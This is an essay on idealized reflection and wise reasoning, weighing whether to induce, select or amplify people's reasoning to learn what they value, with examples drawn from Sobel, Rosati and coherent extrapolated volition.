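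This argument applies only to wishes that rest on an oversight. Suppose Victor wants his elderly aunt to leave him her house. He admits that he doesn't know what is in her will, considers how his visits look to her, expects that she may change her mind, and looks for an arrangement that his cousins could accept. Raters would score his reasoning highly. His wise state gives us a clear picture of what he values, which is mostly the house, but it doesn't help us learn what he ought to value. Victor would not count as wise under the common wisdom model, which also requires moral aspirations, but the scales and the instructions mainly concern the model's other component, reasoning.

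Wise reasoning isn't neutral between values either. Suppose a town councillor in 1840 is sure that a mill should not employ eight-year-olds, and the owner offers to cut their day from fourteen hours to ten. Scorers would credit the search for compromise, so an instruction that made her search harder would raise her score and might also lead her to accept the offer. The definition of this feature does allow her to refuse, and third-person writing didn't increase the search for compromise in the four-week study. But if inducing wise reasoning meant pushing people toward compromise, the results would reflect the scale's idea of a good outcome as well as the person's own values.

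### Which state speaks for the person

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argued that we cannot identify what is good for a person with what she would prefer if she were fully informed. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author summarize four of Sobel's objections and apply them to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. One objection is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there is an idealized version of her for each moment, and these versions may give conflicting advice. Preferring one version seems arbitrary, and combining them requires some way of weighing one against another.

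The research on wise reasoning makes this problem worse, because a person's outlook apparently changes from day to day. But it also seems to offer a solution, which is to listen to people when they are reasoning most wisely. The economist John Harsanyi, whom crazy88 and the co-author quote, proposed something similar in 1982. He defined a person's rational wants partly by the preferences they would have in the "state of mind most conducive to rational choice."

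The state in which someone reasons best may not be the one that best represents her. Suppose Ruth has spent twenty years keeping the peace in her family. When she is calm, she considers everyone else's point of view so thoroughly that she forgets her own. She admits that she is tired of paying for her brother only when she is angry. Her angry reasoning is worse in most respects, but it includes something true about what she wants that her calm reasoning leaves out.

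If we ask Ruth which of her states she trusts, her answer will depend on the state she is in. Her approval of the wise state while she is in it is weak evidence that she should trust it. People at an all-night rally or on a drug often feel that they finally see what matters, and someone who had been brainwashed could sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

So it seems reasonable to require that people also accept the results in their ordinary states. Rosati (1995) argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and that a fully informed adviser may care about quite different things. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of herself would want her to. Murphy (1999) likens this worry to an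 old objection to social-contract theories, that an agreement between imaginary people doesn't bind real ones. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition behind theories that define a person's good by her desires, that the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it.

Inducing wise reasoning meets this requirement better than most kinds of idealization, because Ruth sometimes reaches these wise states by herself. Norlin notes that Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions," in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information, which is close to a description of a good day. Inducing also has a natural stopping point, which is how Ruth reasons on her best ordinary days. If we instead improved her by adding knowledge and intelligence, we could always ask what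 a still more intelligent Ruth would say.

Ruth may also have ideals that her present desires don't live up to, such as being more patient with her family. Rosati thinks full-information accounts handle such ideals badly because they identify a person with her current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count a person's ideals among her motives. If he is right, Ruth's ideal of patience is already part of what she cares about, and a state in which she is patient is less foreign to her than it would be to someone who admires ruthlessness.

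But if every ordinary state had a veto, Ruth's fury on Sunday night could overrule a month of calm thought. crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament in which versions of a person from different times and paths of development vote and trade with one another. They admit that its members may need to be carefully selected, since a random choice might fill it with insane versions. A parliament of Ruth's states would have the same difficulty. If each state gets seats in proportion to the days she spends in it each year, her wisest states will be a small minority, but if only wise states get seats, we have already given them authority before any vote takes place.

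A less formal test would be to have a person respond in one state to the reasons she gave in another. On a calm day, Ruth writes down her reasons for giving Daniel until August, and she reads them the next time she is angry. If her only response is that she hadn't thought of the café's high season, that counts in favor of the calm conclusion. If she points out that Daniel laughed when she first asked for the money, which she had left out because she was trying to be fair, the calm conclusion needs revising. We have more reason to call a conclusion hers if it survives several rounds of this than if she reached it on a single day, though the rounds may not converge.

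How much this matters depends on what the reflection is for. crazy88 and the co-author distinguish theories that define what is good for someone from methods that help others find it out. A definition has to give a clear answer in every case, so a theorist who defines Ruth's good by her wise states must say which states count. Someone who only wants evidence about her values can consult her in several states and give more weight to the wiser ones. If her answers differ between states, her values may be unsettled on that question.

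### Who sets the conditions

Suppose Daniel pays for a weekend away so that Ruth can think about the loan. The host has her write about the quarrel in the third person. She also reads letters that she and Daniel wrote to each other as children, and their parents come to lunch. By Monday she has decided to forget the debt. Suppose instead that a friend who lost his savings to a relative arranges the weekend. Ruth does the same writing, but she reads all of Daniel's broken promises and has lunch with a woman whose brother never repaid her. By Monday she has decided to call a lawyer. On both weekends she might consider other perspectives, admit what she doesn't know and search for a compromise. The scale would not distinguish between the two weekends, because it measures how she reasons, not what she concludes.

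In the election experiment, the Icelandic viewpoint may have moderated students' political views by some route other than wiser reasoning, and a designer who wanted moderate answers could use it for that effect. Nearly all of those students were liberals, so the experiment can't show whether the viewpoint would moderate conservatives' views as much.

One precaution is to prefer conditions that don't supply content. The letters and the lunch guests introduce Daniel's promises or Ruth's childhood, while sleep, time and third-person writing don't. But even a condition without content can favor one side. Distance tends to make emotions less vivid, and a grievance may lose more force than a legal argument. It would help to have people with opposite interests agree on the conditions beforehand, or to run the reflection under each side's conditions and compare. If Ruth reaches the same conclusion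 on both weekends, we can't credit it to either host. If she doesn't, we learn how much the result depended on the host.

Whoever selects the people also has power. Daniel could look for a judge who is wise by any measure and also known to be lenient with brothers. This power is cruder, since he has to take the judge's views as they are, whereas someone designing conditions can adjust details one by one until Ruth gives the answer the designer wants. Yudkowsky's limit of about three attempts was meant to prevent this kind of gerrymandering, and it would suit conditions as well as starting points. But selecting people takes the decision away from everyone else. If a whole town reflects under the same conditions, they may all be steered in one direction, but each person still has a say.

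### What no brief state supplies

Suppose Ruth has to decide whether her mother, who has dementia, should have heart surgery. Ruth on her best day will wisely recognize that she doesn't know enough to decide, but she still won't know what surgery does to people with dementia. A nurse who has cared for such patients for thirty years may give a better answer even on a mediocre day. If wise thinking helps people apply knowledge, as Grossmann holds, they need to have the relevant knowledge first.

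A brief state also can't give people some capacities. We can induce sympathy, for example, only in people who sometimes feel it. Discussing Rosati's second objection, that the idea of an ideal adviser may not be coherent, Norlin compares a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. If a man has never cared how others feel, telling him to take their perspective may get him to list their likely reactions, but it won't teach him what a friendship is worth.

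These are good reasons to select people for some tasks, but weaker reasons to let them decide what someone else values. If the nurse decides about the surgery, her decision reflects how she weighs a longer life against a confusing month in hospital, and Ruth's mother might have weighed them differently. Even a very wise stranger who is right about what is good in general can be wrong about what Ruth's mother cares about. So selection fits best where idealized reflection is supposed to tell us what people ought to value, and where we have some reason to think the people we select have good aims as well as good reasoning.

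Amplifying is the only remedy in Loeb's example of the poisoned glass, since no amount of calm would reveal the poison. A little amplifying seems harmless, as when someone explains the risks of surgery to Ruth. But the more we amplify, the stronger Sobel's other objections become. He worries that a fully informed version of a person might see her ordinary life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and might conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. He also considers how an adviser could compare very different lives. She would have to live each one in turn, forget it before starting the next, and finally remember them all, and Sobel doubts that she could do this and keep both her sanity and her ability to judge. More generally, in a passage Murphy quotes, he says that the limitations we would remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as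 we do.

None of this applies to a good night's sleep. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account that requires a person to know only what she is capable of knowing, and a modest form of amplifying could stay within that limit.

### Combining the methods

We can use different methods for different parts of the reflection. Ruth can make the decision about her mother in conditions that help her reason well, after the nurse has explained the surgery and Hanna, whom she trusts with hard questions, has talked it over with her. She then selects her advisers, amplifies her knowledge and induces a better state in herself, but still decides by her own values or her mother's.

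It probably makes sense to induce the better state before adding information, because if Ruth is angry when she gets the café's accounts, she may search them for proof that Daniel is lying. The gains from selecting people and from instructing them may also overlap. The students who cared most about virtue reasoned about as wisely about their own conflicts as about a friend's, so people like them may gain little from an instruction to take a distant view. If the gains did add up, people chosen after nine days of observation who also followed a distancing instruction would score about 1.7 standard deviations above an average person without help (0.99 from selection and 0.7 from the instruction), but the true figure is probably lower.

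The premises therefore support part of the conclusion. A description of idealized reflection should say what state people reflect in, whoever they are, because even the people the foundation picks would reason worse than average on one day in seven. But the premises don't show that selection is unnecessary, because the gains from selection are at least as large as any that an experiment has induced, and some questions need knowledge that most people lack.

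The case for inducing wise reasoning is strongest when we want to learn what a particular person values. Inducing a state she sometimes reaches on her own leaves her values more or less intact, while consulting a wiser person instead brings in that person's values. If we want to learn what people ought to value, neither method is enough unless wise reasoning also tends to improve people's aims. A first test of this would be to induce wise reasoning in people like Victor and see whether they still want the house.
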